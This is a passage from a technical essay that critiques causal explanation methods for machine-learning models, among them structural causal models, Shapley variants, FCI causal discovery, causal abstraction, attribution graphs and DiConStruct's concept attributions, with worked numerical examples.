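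The second theorem is that the true SCM is also necessary. Any model that differs from it in even one structural equation, or in the distribution of its exogenous variables, must get at least one of the six questions wrong. To prove this, Karimi assumes that the questions form a "separating family", meaning that any two different SCMs under consideration give different answers to at least one question.

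That assumption already contains nearly all of the necessity result. A wrong model differs from the true one, so the two must disagree on some question. The true model's answer is correct by definition, so the wrong model's answer is incorrect.

Karimi gives a reason to include the causal relations between concepts. Different causal graphs can produce the same data, and the data alone then cannot distinguish them. But at least one arrow points in a different direction, and an intervention on that arrow will reveal the difference. In the payment model, returning A to its average lowers the score to 0.06 if A causes B and to 0.30 if B causes A.

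This reasoning covers models whose arrows differ, but two SCMs with the same arrows can have different equations. In the toy model of smoking, the equation for cholesterol is C = 0.2 + 0.3 × S + U_C. Replacing U_C with 2 × V_C, where V_C is half of U_C, changes the structural equation and the exogenous distribution but leaves every observation, intervention and counterfactual about smoking, cholesterol and risk the same. The theorem holds only if the class of models excludes such pairs or treats them as one model.

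The theorem also guarantees less to an individual user than the word "necessary" suggests, because a wrong model must fail on at least one of the six questions, but that may not be the one she asked. An analyst with the wrong arrow between A and B will misjudge the effect of changing one of them, but she will still be right about the direct weights and about the fact that the score would have been average if both concepts had been average.

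Karimi replies that the theorems define a "normative ideal" and are not a tautology. He compares the true SCM to the Bayes optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible error rate. Engineers almost never have this classifier, but they try to approach its performance. He sees the true SCM as a similar target for the field, and practical explanation methods as approximate attempts to discover it. He accepts that how much causal knowledge an explanation needs depends on its user's purpose, and that explanations based on correlation may be enough for a user who only wants to detect patterns, biases or anomalies.

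This is reasonable as a statement of what a perfect explanation would match, but it doesn't specify how close an approximation has to be. Karimi himself lists that among the open problems, including how errors in a discovered causal model affect debugging and users' trust. The comparison with classifiers is also imperfect, because test data show how often a classifier is wrong even when nobody knows the optimal one, but no medical record contains the cholesterol level a smoker would have had if she had never smoked.

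The theorems thus add little to the argument from the payment and loan examples. In those examples, specific errors about causal relations lead to specific wrong answers. This is enough to justify including the relations relevant to a user's question, but not to show that every explanation needs a complete and true SCM.

### Do people reason with structural causal models?

Karimi also presents an objection to his position, that people may not think about causes the way SCMs represent them. On this view, people reason with intuitive theories of how the world works. They understand a physical scene through objects, forces, and properties such as mass and friction, not through a graph of variables. They ask what would have happened if an object had not been there, or if a reasonable person had acted differently. Such questions are hard to express in an SCM, whose variables usually stand for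 particular events or predefined states.

One response is to build models with several levels of abstraction, closer to the way people organise their knowledge. Karimi considers this work promising but unfinished, and notes that critics may want different tools, such as probabilistic programs or models inspired by physics. His main claim is that the questions are causal and that SCMs are one principled way to answer them.

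The objection is about the form of a causal explanation. It is not a reason to prefer a plain list of attributions, which has even less room for objects, forces or the conduct of a reasonable person. How serious the objection is depends on the concepts. "What if the device had not been suspicious?" fits an SCM well because it changes the value of one variable and leaves the rest of the model in place. "What if a more careful analyst had set up the customer's account?" fits only if someone has already included the analyst's care as a variable.

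## Does the causal graph describe the model or the world?

An arrow from smoking to cholesterol in an explanation could describe patients' bodies, the model that scored them, or the explainer that produced the arrow. The loan and rice-harvest examples show why causal relations in the world matter, but a local explanation is supposed to explain a model, which may not reproduce those relations.

### Three meanings of an arrow

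In the toy graph, the arrow from smoking to cholesterol could mean any of the following:

- **In the world:** if a smoker had never smoked, her cholesterol would be lower.
- **Inside the black-box model:** changing the model's internal representation of smoking, the pattern of activations that stands for it, would change its internal representation of cholesterol.
- **In the surrogate explainer:** the equation for cholesterol takes the smoking value as an input.

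None of these implies the others. A network might take cholesterol straight from a blood test and never connect it with smoking, although smoking raises cholesterol in the body. A surrogate's designer can choose which way its arrows point. In the payment example, where the data fit both directions equally well, a surrogate with either arrow between device and address could reproduce all the concept values and scores.

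Each meaning also requires its own evidence. A claim about patients requires medical knowledge or a study of people, and a claim about the model's internals requires an experiment on its activations. Reading the surrogate's equations is enough to confirm a claim about the surrogate.

DiConStruct's graph describes both the data and the model. Moreira and colleagues fit the concept equations to concept labels and the output equation to the black-box score. An arrow from smoking to cholesterol therefore describes a pattern in the labelled data, whereas an arrow from cholesterol to the score describes how the model responds. The training does not test whether the black-box model itself connects the two concepts. For LightGBM, one of the models in the fraud experiments, it is hard to say what such a connection would be, because LightGBM sums the outputs of many decision trees and has no layers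 of activations to examine.

The local version of DiConStruct makes it even harder to tell whether the graph describes the model or the world. Its weights vary from case to case, and the functions that set them take the black-box score as an input, even for arrows between two concepts. Moreira and colleagues include the score so that the surrogate imitates the black box more accurately. As a result, if a hospital replaced its risk model, the arrow from smoking to cholesterol could change in strength for the same patient, even though her body had not changed. The global version avoids this by using fixed weights.

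A pattern in the data may also not hold in the world. Bjøru and colleagues built an SCM for more than 200,000 celebrity photographs. Few of the celebrities have grey hair, so the SCM's equation for grey hair implies that about three-quarters of people would not go grey at any age. The graph also has an arrow from gender to smiling, which they defend as shorthand for the effect of social expectations. But they left out a link between age and gender that was also present in the data, because they considered it an accident of how the photographs were collected. They could not have settled either choice from the data.

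### The patient and her record

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes an object's true features from the algorithm's inputs. The two have the same values in ordinary use, but an analyst can change the entry "smoker" in a patient's record without changing whether the patient smokes, and the model responds only to the entry.

This separation makes the causal question much easier. Suppose the analyst sets the inputs in a group T to chosen values x_T. The average output is then

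E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)]

where X_rest stands for the other inputs, drawn from their usual joint distribution. Y is the output of the algorithm, not a fact about the patient. The formula requires only one piece of causal knowledge, that the inputs cause the output. The analyst doesn't need to know whether smoking raises cholesterol.

Janzing and colleagues give an example in which ignoring the separation leads to a wrong answer. A model receives two yes-or-no inputs that always agree in the data, and it simply returns the first. Each value is equally common, so the average output is 0.5. For a case where both inputs are 1, consider the Shapley value of the second input:

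- If the calculation uses what the second input reveals about the first, learning the second input raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. Learning it after the first adds nothing. The average of 0.5 and 0 is 0.25, so an input that the model ignores receives half of the total credit.
- If the calculation changes the second input by hand and leaves the first at its usual distribution, the expected output stays at 0.5. The second input receives no credit.

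SHAP's original theory called for the first calculation, which its software approximated with the second. Janzing and colleagues concluded that the second calculation was the correct one, and they warned against "improving" the software by bringing it closer to the theory.

The same distinction separates two questions a patient might ask. For the smoker with cholesterol of 0.8, the original toy model predicts a risk of 0.70, and so does a second model, R = 0.1 + 0.75 × C, which does not take smoking as an input.

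| | Model with smoking and cholesterol | Model with cholesterol only |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Score if only the smoking entry changed | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Score if she had never smoked | 0.35 | 0.475 |

The question "Did the model use my smoking?" concerns the middle row, which shows that the first model did and the second did not. The question "What would have changed my result?" concerns the bottom row, where smoking matters for both models because it still affects the second model's score through cholesterol. An explanation that attributes 0.225 of the second model's score to smoking is correct about the patient's life but would mislead an auditor who wants to know which inputs the model uses.

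The bottom row may still be the wrong answer if the patient is asking what she can do now, because quitting today is different from never having smoked. Bjøru and colleagues likewise distinguish advice, which concerns the future results of actions someone will actually take, from explanations based on hypothetical changes to the past.

Karimi sorts users' questions in a similar way. He assigns "Why are most successful applicants male?" to the SCM of the world and questions about internal architecture to the SCM of the model. He puts "How can I change my loan rejection?" in a third group, questions about decisions. Answering it requires both SCMs, because the applicant has to know how a raise would affect her savings and what the lender's formula would output for the new figures.

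### Which effect should an explanation report?

Janzing and colleagues favour changing the inputs alone, while Heskes and colleagues also count indirect effects. Bjøru and colleagues add that direct effects depend on which concepts are listed, which is a reason to prefer total effects.

Their example is a classifier that judges from a photograph whether a person is young. If "young" is the only concept in the graph, all of its influence on the prediction counts as direct. If the graph also includes grey hair and glasses, the influence that passes through them counts as indirect. If the graph includes every visible sign of age, the direct effect of "young" falls to zero, although the total effect is the same in all three graphs.

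This argument is strong for concepts such as age, which a classifier can detect only through other visible properties, but weaker when the concept is itself an input. In the toy model, changing only the smoking entry lowers the score by 0.20, no matter how many other concepts an explainer adds to its graph.

Bjøru and colleagues also measured how much the relations between concepts mattered for real classifiers. They calculated how other concepts would change, used an image generator to edit the photograph to match, and ran the classifier on the result. The arrows between concepts describe the world, and the actual classifier makes the prediction, so no surrogate equation is needed. The method does depend on the generator changing only what it is supposed to change.

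In one test, a second classifier had labelled young women without makeup unattractive. The estimated probability that adding makeup would change the label was 0.353 if nothing else changed, and 0.410 if the makeup could also change the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows. For the age classifier, including such relations made almost no difference on average. For people labelled young, the probability that making them old would change the label was 0.972 with the relations and 0.966 without them. For one woman, though, the probabilities were 0.121 and 0, so an average can hide a difference that matters in a local explanation.

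Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, argue that attributions can mislead people even when the model is simple and works well. In their example, a doctor uses blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The glucose level is

G = 85 + 0.4 × C + 40 × Y + U

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is random noise. Carbohydrate intake averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes.

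In this example, a patient with a glucose level of 135 has about a 66% probability of diabetes if their carbohydrate intake was 60, but only about 3% if it was 85, because the larger breakfast explains most of the high reading. An accurate model will therefore predict a lower risk when carbohydrate intake is higher at the same glucose level. Ordinary Shapley values will show this as a negative contribution, which a reader could take to mean that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

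Breakfast and diabetes are independent in this example. They become associated only when the glucose level is held fixed, because both of them affect it. Researchers call a variable with two incoming arrows a collider, and the association that results from holding it fixed collider bias. Martin and Haufe change the Shapley calculation so that it sets the other features by hand instead of observing them:

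importance of X = E[Y | X, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

Here S is the set of other features already taken into account. Setting glucose by hand breaks its links to breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast no longer carries any information about diabetes and gets an importance of zero.

Zero is the right answer to whether breakfast affects diabetes, but not to whether the model used the breakfast entry, since changing that entry from 60 to 85 lowers the prediction from 66% to 3%. Martin and Haufe's Y is the disease, while Janzing and colleagues' Y is the algorithm's output, so their results do not contradict each other. An engineer who took the zero to mean that the model ignores breakfast, and so deleted the column, would make the model's predictions worse.

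### Learning which concepts affect the prediction

Janzing and colleagues' approach works when the concepts are inputs that an analyst can change one at a time. Nobody can do this directly for "wing shape" in a photograph. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) therefore try to learn from existing images which concepts affect the prediction. They adopt the philosopher James Woodward's view that X helps explain Y if some intervention on X would change Y.

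Their method needs concept labels and the model's predictions, but no access to the model itself. It has three steps:

1. Train or obtain a black-box model and record its predictions Ŷ.
2. Run a causal discovery algorithm called FCI on the concept labels and predictions together, with the rule that the prediction cannot cause any concept.
3. Read off which concepts are causes, possible causes or non-causes of the prediction.

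FCI starts with an edge between every pair of variables. It deletes an edge if the two variables are independent once some of the others are held fixed. It then looks for patterns that reveal the direction of the remaining edges. One such pattern comes from a collider, whose two causes can be unrelated until the collider is held fixed, as with breakfast and diabetes.

FCI also allows for causes that nobody has measured, so its graphs have several kinds of edge. For a concept Z, they mean the following:

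| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Z → Ŷ | Z is a cause of the prediction |
| Z ↔ Ŷ | Z and the prediction share an unmeasured cause, and Z is not a cause of the prediction |
| Z o→ Ŷ | Z is a cause of the prediction, or they share an unmeasured cause, or both |
| No edge | Z and the prediction are independent once some set of measured concepts is held fixed |

Sani and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 artificial images containing bars, circles and rectangles. Vertical bars and circles made a positive label more likely. Rectangles had no effect on the label, but they appeared more often alongside circles. A network trained on these images was 81% accurate on new ones. The researchers then left circles off the concept list, as an expert might do by mistake. FCI correctly marked vertical bars as a possible cause and connected rectangles to the prediction with a double-headed arrow, a sign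 that an important concept was missing.

A graph without double-headed arrows, such as the one DiConStruct uses, would have to show rectangles as a cause of the prediction. Only the input causes a model's score, but a short list of concepts describing that input is not guaranteed to include every cause.

The results on real images are harder to assess because the true causes are unknown. For a network that sorted birds into nine groups with 87% accuracy, FCI most consistently selected wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape from 26 attributes. For a network that detected pneumonia, it selected three clinically relevant lung findings, but the dataset had only 239 X-rays. Sani and colleagues call their assessment subjective and say they have no expertise in birds or lungs.

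Whether a concept has an arrow to the prediction also depends on which other concepts the graph includes. In the toy model that uses only cholesterol, smoking would have an arrow to the score if the graph omitted cholesterol, even though the model never receives the smoking entry. Such an arrow is evidence that smoking affects the score, but not that the model represents smoking.

Sani and colleagues suggest checking the graph's arrows by altering a concept in realistic images and seeing whether the prediction changes. They describe a case where researchers compared the same skin photographs with and without violet markings and found that the markings affected how likely a commercial tool was to detect cancer. Bjøru and colleagues' edited faces extend this kind of test to concepts that cannot be drawn on skin.

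### Does the model contain the same relations?

Changing the input shows whether a concept affects the output, but not how the model produces that effect. Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a network, where they can intervene on any activation.

Causal abstraction is one way to do the grouping that Karimi calls for. It tests whether a small causal model whose variables are concepts correctly describes a large network. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) developed an experimental form of it in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. The main tool is the interchange intervention, in which an experimenter runs the network on one input but replaces some of its activations with those it produces on another input.

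Suppose a network decides whether to block payments, and we suspect that it follows two rules. A device is suspicious if it is both new and in a foreign location. The network blocks a payment if the device is suspicious or the delivery address is unusual. We also suspect that a particular group of neurons, H, represents "suspicious device". To test this, we choose two payments:

| | New device | Foreign location | Unusual address | Suspicious device | Blocked |
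|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base payment | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Source payment | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Base payment with "suspicious device" from the source | yes | yes | no | no | no |

Without intervention, the network blocks both payments. We run it on the base payment but overwrite the activations of H with their values from the source payment. If H represents "suspicious device", the network will behave as if the device were not suspicious, and it should approve the payment because the address is not unusual either. If H represents the final decision to block, the swap will change nothing, because both payments led to that decision. The test can therefore distinguish the two hypotheses even though the network's ordinary outputs are the same.

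For a base input b and a source input s, the requirement is

N(b, with H set to H(s)) = M(b, with D set to D(s))

where N is the network, M is the small causal model and D is the concept "suspicious device". Researchers repeat the test on many pairs and report the share for which the two sides agree, called interchange intervention accuracy. Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They found that a network based on the language model BERT shared parts of the causal structure of a logical model of the task, while a simpler network did not.

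The same kind of swap could test an arrow between concepts. If another group of neurons represents "unusual address", an experimenter can overwrite the device neurons and see whether the address neurons change. If they don't, the network has no arrow from device to address, even if thieves who take over devices do send goods to new addresses. A surrogate that only imitates scores cannot provide this evidence.

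Finding the right neurons is the hard part, because a concept may be spread across many neurons that also represent other things. Researchers often search for a mathematical transformation that separates the concept out. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, a search with no limit on the transformation's complexity can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they achieved 100% interchange intervention accuracy on a language task using randomly initialised networks that could not do it. In such a case, the transformation performs the computation that the experimenter attributes to the network. High accuracy is therefore convincing only if the transformation is simple, and researchers have to justify that restriction separately.

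### Attribution graphs

Causal abstraction starts with a hypothesis about which concepts a network uses. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) instead learn a dictionary of features from a language model's activations. They then draw an attribution graph, which shows how these features led to the model's output for one prompt. The graph is a local explanation, but people have to name its features afterwards.

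To build it, they train a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it imitates the calculations that turn one set of activations into later ones. They substitute it for those parts of the language model and fix some of the model's other calculations at the values they had for the prompt. One feature then affects the next in a linear way, and the arrow between them has the strength

arrow from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

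For example, if a feature for "Texas" has an activation of 3 and its weight to a feature for "say Austin" is 0.5, the arrow between them has a strength of 1.5. A feature's total input is the sum of the strengths of its incoming arrows, plus a constant.

The transcoder's imitation is imperfect, so the graph also contains error terms. If part of the original model produces the value 10 and the transcoder produces 9.2, the error term is 0.8. Adding it back makes the graph reproduce the model's output exactly for that prompt. In the graph, an error term has arrows leading out but none leading in, like an exogenous variable. But it stands for calculations inside the model that the features failed to capture, and those calculations might change if someone changed an earlier feature. An exact match on the original prompt therefore does not guarantee that the graph correctly predicts the result of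 an intervention.

For this reason, Anthropic's researchers also intervene on the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from "Dallas" to "Austin" through "Texas", and a more direct one. When the researchers replaced the activations for Texas with those for California, the model output "Sacramento". This is good evidence for an arrow inside the model, but the world has no corresponding arrow, because Dallas does not cause Texas.

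Without such an experiment, an attribution graph describes a surrogate, though one that copies more of the model's internals than DiConStruct does. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the largest transcoder version of the model they tested without error terms and fixed calculations, it chose the same most likely next word as the original only about half the time. The fixed calculations include the attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, so the graphs do not explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. People also have to remove minor features and group similar ones by hand to make the graphs readable. Lindsey and colleagues reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

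## What does the structural causal model of a single prediction contain?

In Moreira and colleagues' fraud experiments, DiConStruct's structural causal model (SCM) of one payment contains six concept values, six exogenous variables, a causal graph that engineers supply, a weight for each arrow in the graph, and an equation for the score. With six concepts and a score, the graph can have at most 21 arrows, 15 between concepts and 6 from concepts to the score.

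### Concept values

Each concept has a value between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the concept is present. A smoking value of 0.88 means that the explainer estimates an 88% probability that the patient is a smoker, and doesn't measure how much she smokes.

The equations use the logit of this probability:

σ⁻¹(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0, 0.88 has a logit of about 2, and 0.12 has a logit of about −2. The sigmoid function σ converts a logit back into a probability. Logits have no upper or lower limit, so an equation can add up any number of influences and σ will still return a valid probability.

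Without concept values, the SCM could describe how smoking generally affects cholesterol but not whether this patient smokes, so the question "What if she had not smoked?" would have no actual value to change.

Using probabilities as values has a drawback. A patient's cholesterol depends on whether she smokes, but in the SCM it depends on the probability the explainer assigns to her smoking. If another patient smokes just as much but her record is vague about it, the SCM will give her lower values for both smoking and cholesterol.

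### Arrows and weights

Each arrow passes a contribution from one concept to another, or from a concept to the score. In the version of DiConStruct with global weights, the arrow from concept j to concept k contributes

m_{j,k} = σ⁻¹(ĉ_j) × w_{j,k}

Here ĉ_j is the value of concept j, and w_{j,k} is a weight that DiConStruct learns in training and then uses for every case.

An absent concept can contribute as much as a present one, because its logit is negative rather than zero. In the toy graph for cardiac arrest, the patient is unlikely to smoke. The arrow from smoking to cholesterol is red, for a negative contribution, and the arrow from smoking to body weight is blue, for a positive one. The cholesterol arrow is red because its positive weight is multiplied by a negative logit, not because smoking lowers cholesterol. For a smoker, both arrows would change colour, although the weights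 would stay the same.

Contributions are zero when a concept's probability is 0.5, which is far above the typical probability of a rare concept. Fraud analysts found a suspicious device in 11.7% of the transactions they labelled by hand. If the explainer gives a payment that probability, the logit is about −2, so the arrows leaving "suspicious device" can carry large contributions even though the payment's device is not unusual. The constant in the receiving equation can cancel these contributions, but a reader looking only at the arrows wouldn't know.

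We need the arrows between concepts to tell whether a change in smoking would also change cholesterol. With the arrows but no weights, we would know that cholesterol depends on smoking but not by how much, and sometimes we would not know the direction of the overall effect. In the toy graph, smoking makes high cholesterol more likely and high body weight less likely. If high cholesterol and high body weight both raise the predicted risk, we need the weights to tell whether the patient's predicted risk would have been higher or lower without smoking.

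### One exogenous variable per concept

The full equation for a concept is

ĉ_k = σ( b_k + σ⁻¹(u_k) + Σ_{j ∈ PA_k} m_{j,k} )

It has three terms inside the sigmoid:

- b_k is a constant learned in training.
- u_k is the concept's exogenous variable, a number between 0 and 1 that differs from case to case.
- The sum adds the contributions from the concept's direct causes, which Moreira and colleagues write as PA_k, for "parents".

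DiConStruct first computes the values of the concepts that have no causes in the graph and then follows the arrows, so the values of a concept's causes are known before its own equation is evaluated.

A neural network computes all the exogenous variables from the input x. If a concept has no causes in the graph, its value depends only on its exogenous variable and the constant. For cholesterol, the exogenous variable represents the information about cholesterol in the patient's record that smoking doesn't account for. In the toy model at the start, U_C stood for influences such as diet and inheritance, whether or not anyone had recorded them, but DiConStruct's exogenous variables can include only influences that leave some trace in the input. Training also encourages these variables to be independent of one another, which is a condition for drawing valid causal conclusions.

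Without exogenous variables, every patient with the same smoking value would have the same cholesterol value. The SCM could then estimate what happens to smokers in general but not what would have happened to this patient.

### The output equation

The score has a similar equation:

ŷ_B = σ( b_B + Σ_{j ∈ PA_B} m_{j,B} )

ŷ_B is the surrogate's estimate of the black-box score. The sum covers the concepts with arrows into the score. There is no exogenous variable here, so with global weights two patients with the same values for those concepts always get the same estimate, even if the black-box model gives them different scores.

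This equation makes the SCM an explanation of a prediction. Without it, we could still work out how a patient's cholesterol would change if she did not smoke, but not how her predicted risk would change.

### Weights calculated for each case

The local version of DiConStruct replaces the fixed weight with a function:

m_{j,k} = σ⁻¹(ĉ_j) × W_{j,k}(u, y_B)

W_{j,k} calculates the arrow's weight from all the exogenous variables, written together as u, and from the actual black-box score y_B.

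Global weights can still produce a local explanation, because the concept values and exogenous variables differ between patients, and the same change in logits can change the probability by different amounts. For example, lowering the output's logit by 2 reduces a risk of 0.77 to 0.31 and a risk of 0.12 to 0.02.

Local weights let the model represent interactions. For example, a new device may be suspicious mainly when the payment comes from an unusual country. With a global weight, a new device adds the same amount to the logit wherever the payment comes from. A local weight can be large for foreign payments and close to zero for domestic ones.

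The local version departs from the usual definition of an SCM, though. In the definition in Moreira and colleagues' appendix, each equation depends only on a variable's direct causes and its own exogenous variable. But a local weight on the arrow from smoking to cholesterol can also depend on the exogenous variable for smoking. Within a single case, the weights are fixed numbers, so the SCM for that case fits the usual definition.

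The difference matters when we change the patient from a smoker to a non-smoker. Her exogenous variables stay the same, so the arrow keeps the weight that DiConStruct calculated for a smoker. If smoking has no causes in the graph, we cannot check this weight against the training data, because every training case with a smoker's exogenous variable also had a smoker's concept value.

### Abduction, action and prediction

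Suppose the equations for one patient are as follows, with invented weights and every variable expressed as a logit:

smoking = 2

cholesterol = −0.5 + smoking = 1.5

output = −1 + 0.5 × smoking + 0.8 × cholesterol = 1.2

These correspond to probabilities of 0.88 for smoking, 0.82 for high cholesterol and 0.77 for the predicted risk. The −0.5 in the second equation combines the constant with the patient's exogenous variable. DiConStruct uses Pearl's three steps of abduction, action and prediction to calculate what her score would have been if she had not smoked.

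**Abduction** fixes the exogenous variables for this patient. In the toy model, this meant working backwards from the observed facts. DiConStruct doesn't need to do this, because its neural network has already predicted the exogenous variables from her record. But DiConStruct may not reproduce the known facts, whereas working backwards always does. If her doctor knows that she smokes but the explainer estimates a 0.3 probability that she does, the counterfactual will start from 0.3.

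**Action** removes any arrows into smoking and sets it to a new value. In principle, an absent concept has a probability of 0 and a present one has a probability of 1. But the logits of 0 and 1 are infinite, so in their fraud example Moreira and colleagues used the 5th and 95th percentiles of each concept's values in the training data, following the original CBM paper. For a rare concept, the 95th percentile may still be a fairly low probability. If the explainer almost never gave "suspicious device" a probability above 0.4, then "present" would mean 0.4. In our example, we set smoking to a logit of −2, which is a probability of 0.12.

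**Prediction** reruns the equations with the new value. Cholesterol falls to −0.5 − 2 = −2.5, and the output falls to −1 − 1 − 2 = −4, so her predicted risk would have been 0.02.

The answer depends on her exogenous variable, which is −0.5 in the cholesterol equation. A smoker whose value was +1 would have a predicted risk of 0.92, and it would have been 0.06 if she had not smoked.

### Is DiConStruct's attribution a total effect?

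In the calculation above, changing smoking also changes cholesterol. If we keep cholesterol at 1.5 instead, the output is −1 − 1 + 1.2 = −0.8, a predicted risk of 0.31.

| | Smoking | Cholesterol | Output | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual case | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| Smoking changes and cholesterol responds | −2 | −2.5 | −4.0 | 0.02 |
| Smoking changes and cholesterol stays fixed | −2 | 1.5 | −0.8 | 0.31 |

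The total effect of the change is −0.75 and the direct effect is −0.46. In logits, the total change of −5.2 is the sum of −2.0 directly from smoking and −3.2 through cholesterol. Changes in probability do not add up this way, because σ flattens out near 0 and 1. If cholesterol responded to the change but the output equation still used the old smoking value, the risk would be 0.12, a change of −0.65. Adding the direct effect of −0.46 would give −1.11, but a risk of 0.77 cannot fall by more than 0.77.

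Moreira and colleagues call their concept attribution the total concept effect, or TCE, and define it as

TCE(C_k := a) = P_{do(C_k := a)}(Y_B = 1) − P(Y_B = 1)

The first term is the probability of a positive prediction after concept k is set to a, and the second is the probability in the actual case. This formula could describe either calculation. But when Moreira and colleagues describe the prediction step, they compute the new score "leaving all the remaining concept predictions fixed". For our patient, this gives a score of 0.31, and the effect is direct. They kept both the name and this description in the conference proceedings version.

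There are some signs that they meant a total effect. They cite Pearl's three steps, and in Pearl's prediction step the effects of an intervention propagate through the model. In an appendix, they also write that the causal graph allows both direct and indirect effects to serve as attributions. Perhaps "remaining" was supposed to mean only the concepts that the intervention does not affect, but the word "all" makes this unlikely. They explain what happens to the other concepts only in their description of the prediction step. If their software follows that description, the attributions are direct effects and are misnamed. Only the code of the experiments could show what the software calculates.

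Whether we use direct or total effects can change which concept appears most important. Setting our patient's cholesterol to −2 and leaving smoking unchanged lowers the risk by 0.60, to 0.17. This is both the direct and the total effect of cholesterol, since cholesterol affects no other concept. Cholesterol therefore has a larger direct effect than smoking (0.60 against 0.46) but a smaller total effect (0.60 against 0.75).

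Keeping the other concepts fixed also makes a direct effect no more causal than an attribution from a CBM. To compare the two methods, Moreira and colleagues calculated CBM attributions in the same way, by overwriting one concept, leaving the others unchanged and recomputing the output. Neither attribution shows what would change if a patient stopped smoking and her cholesterol responded, which is the weakness they criticised in CBMs.

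The problem is easy to fix because the SCM already contains the arrow from smoking to cholesterol. After changing a concept, the explainer only has to recalculate the concepts that depend on it before computing the score. *Causal Dependence Plots*, by Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, presents a graphical method that shows how a model's prediction changes with one predictor when the other predictors change in response.

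An explainer could also report both effects, as long as it labels them correctly.

### A payment from the fraud data

Moreira and colleagues illustrate their method with one payment to an online retailer. The first part of the explanation is a graph that connects the score with six concepts: suspicious device, suspicious email, suspicious delivery, suspicious items, high-speed ordering and good customer history. Each concept is a circle shaded from white (unlikely) to black (likely). Blue arrows show an increase in the value of the concept or score they point to, red arrows show a decrease, and stronger colours mean larger contributions. The second part is a bar chart of the six concept attributions, on a scale from 0 to 0.16.

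"Suspicious device", the concept with the highest attribution, also has a strong positive arrow into the fraud score. The absence of "good customer history" can make other suspicious concepts more likely because the equations multiply its negative logit by a negative weight, which gives a positive contribution.

The graph and the attributions may be inconsistent, though. In the graph, the lack of a good history raises the fraud score partly by making other concepts more likely. If the attributions hold those concepts fixed, the bar for customer history omits this influence. An analyst might then conclude from the chart that the history mattered little, even though it affects several of the warning signs in the graph.

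The bars also combine two interventions. For each concept, Moreira and colleagues calculate the effect of making it present and the effect of making it absent, then add the absolute values:

bar = |TCE(C_k := 1)| + |TCE(C_k := 0)|

This removes the sign, so concepts that lower the fraud score and concepts that raise it both have positive bars. An analyst has to look at the graph to tell them apart.

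The sum also measures how far the concept could move the score in either direction, which differs from its contribution to the actual score. Suppose that "present" means a logit of 2 and "absent" means −2. For our smoker, setting smoking to 2 changes nothing and setting it to −2 lowers the risk by 0.46 if cholesterol stays fixed, so the bar is 0.46. A non-smoker with a smoking logit of −2 and the same cholesterol has an actual risk of 0.31. Setting smoking to 2 raises her risk by 0.46 and setting it to −2 changes nothing, so her bar is also 0.46. With the same weights, the chart looks the same whether smoking raised the patient's score or not smoking lowered it.

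### How much attributions vary between cases

A surrogate explainer may give every case nearly the same attributions, which makes its explanations almost global. To check for this, Moreira and colleagues measured what they call attribution diversity:

D(a) = (1 / KM) × Σ_k Σ_i ( TCE_i(C_k := a) − mean_k(a) )²

K is the number of concepts, M is the number of cases, and mean_k(a) is the average attribution of concept k over all cases. D(0) is the variance of the effect of making a concept absent, and D(1) is the variance of the effect of making it present, both averaged over the concepts.

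The table shows average test-set results for the neural networks that classify birds and payments. For each version of DiConStruct without the independence training, the results come from the graph with the best combination of fidelity and concept accuracy.

| Explainer | Birds, D(0) | Birds, D(1) | Fraud, D(0) | Fraud, D(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiConStruct, global weights | 4.4% | 4.4% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
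| DiConStruct, local weights | 12.1% | 7.6% | 8.7% | 33.1% |
| CBM | 3.7% | 3.7% | 6.4% | 6.4% |

The square roots of these figures give the typical difference between a concept's attributions and their average. For the bird images, this is about 0.21 with global weights, 0.35 with local weights and 0.19 with a CBM. Moreira (2023) presented more diverse attributions as an advantage of the method in the abstract of a talk, *Causal DiConStruct*, the year before the paper came out. The paper's own abstract does not mention more diverse attributions.

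By this measure, the local version adapts its attributions more to each case. It is less clear how much the other figures reveal about the concepts. With global weights and with a CBM, D(0) and D(1) are the same to one decimal place on both datasets. This could happen if setting a concept to 0 or 1 pushed its logit so far that the score ended up close to 0 or 1 in every case. Each attribution would then be a constant minus the case's original score, so the diversity would be the variance of the scores and would be the same for every concept.

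The figure of 33.1% for fraud implies that, in at least some of the local explainers, the same concept raises the fraud score for some payments and lowers it for others. If making a concept present always pushed the score in the same direction, its attributions would all lie between 0 and 1, or all between −1 and 0, and their variance could not exceed 25%. An interaction between concepts could explain the change in direction, but so could badly estimated weights.

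Varied attributions are not necessarily correct, since an explainer that assigned them at random would also have high diversity. Moreira and colleagues show two explainers for the same fraud model, both with fidelity above 90%, concept accuracy above 73%, and a graph with no arrows between concepts. One has a D(0) of 4%, with each concept's attributions close to a central value, while the other has a D(0) of 23%, with attributions spread from −1 to 1. When they disagree about a concept's effect on the black-box score for a payment, at least one must be wrong, and their diversity does not show which.

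Local weights make such disagreements possible even when the surrogate reproduces a score perfectly. Our patient's output is 1.2, so her two weights only have to satisfy the equation

−1 + 2 × (smoking weight) + 1.5 × (cholesterol weight) = 1.2

Many pairs of weights do this. The table shows three of them and the direct effect of changing smoking to −2.

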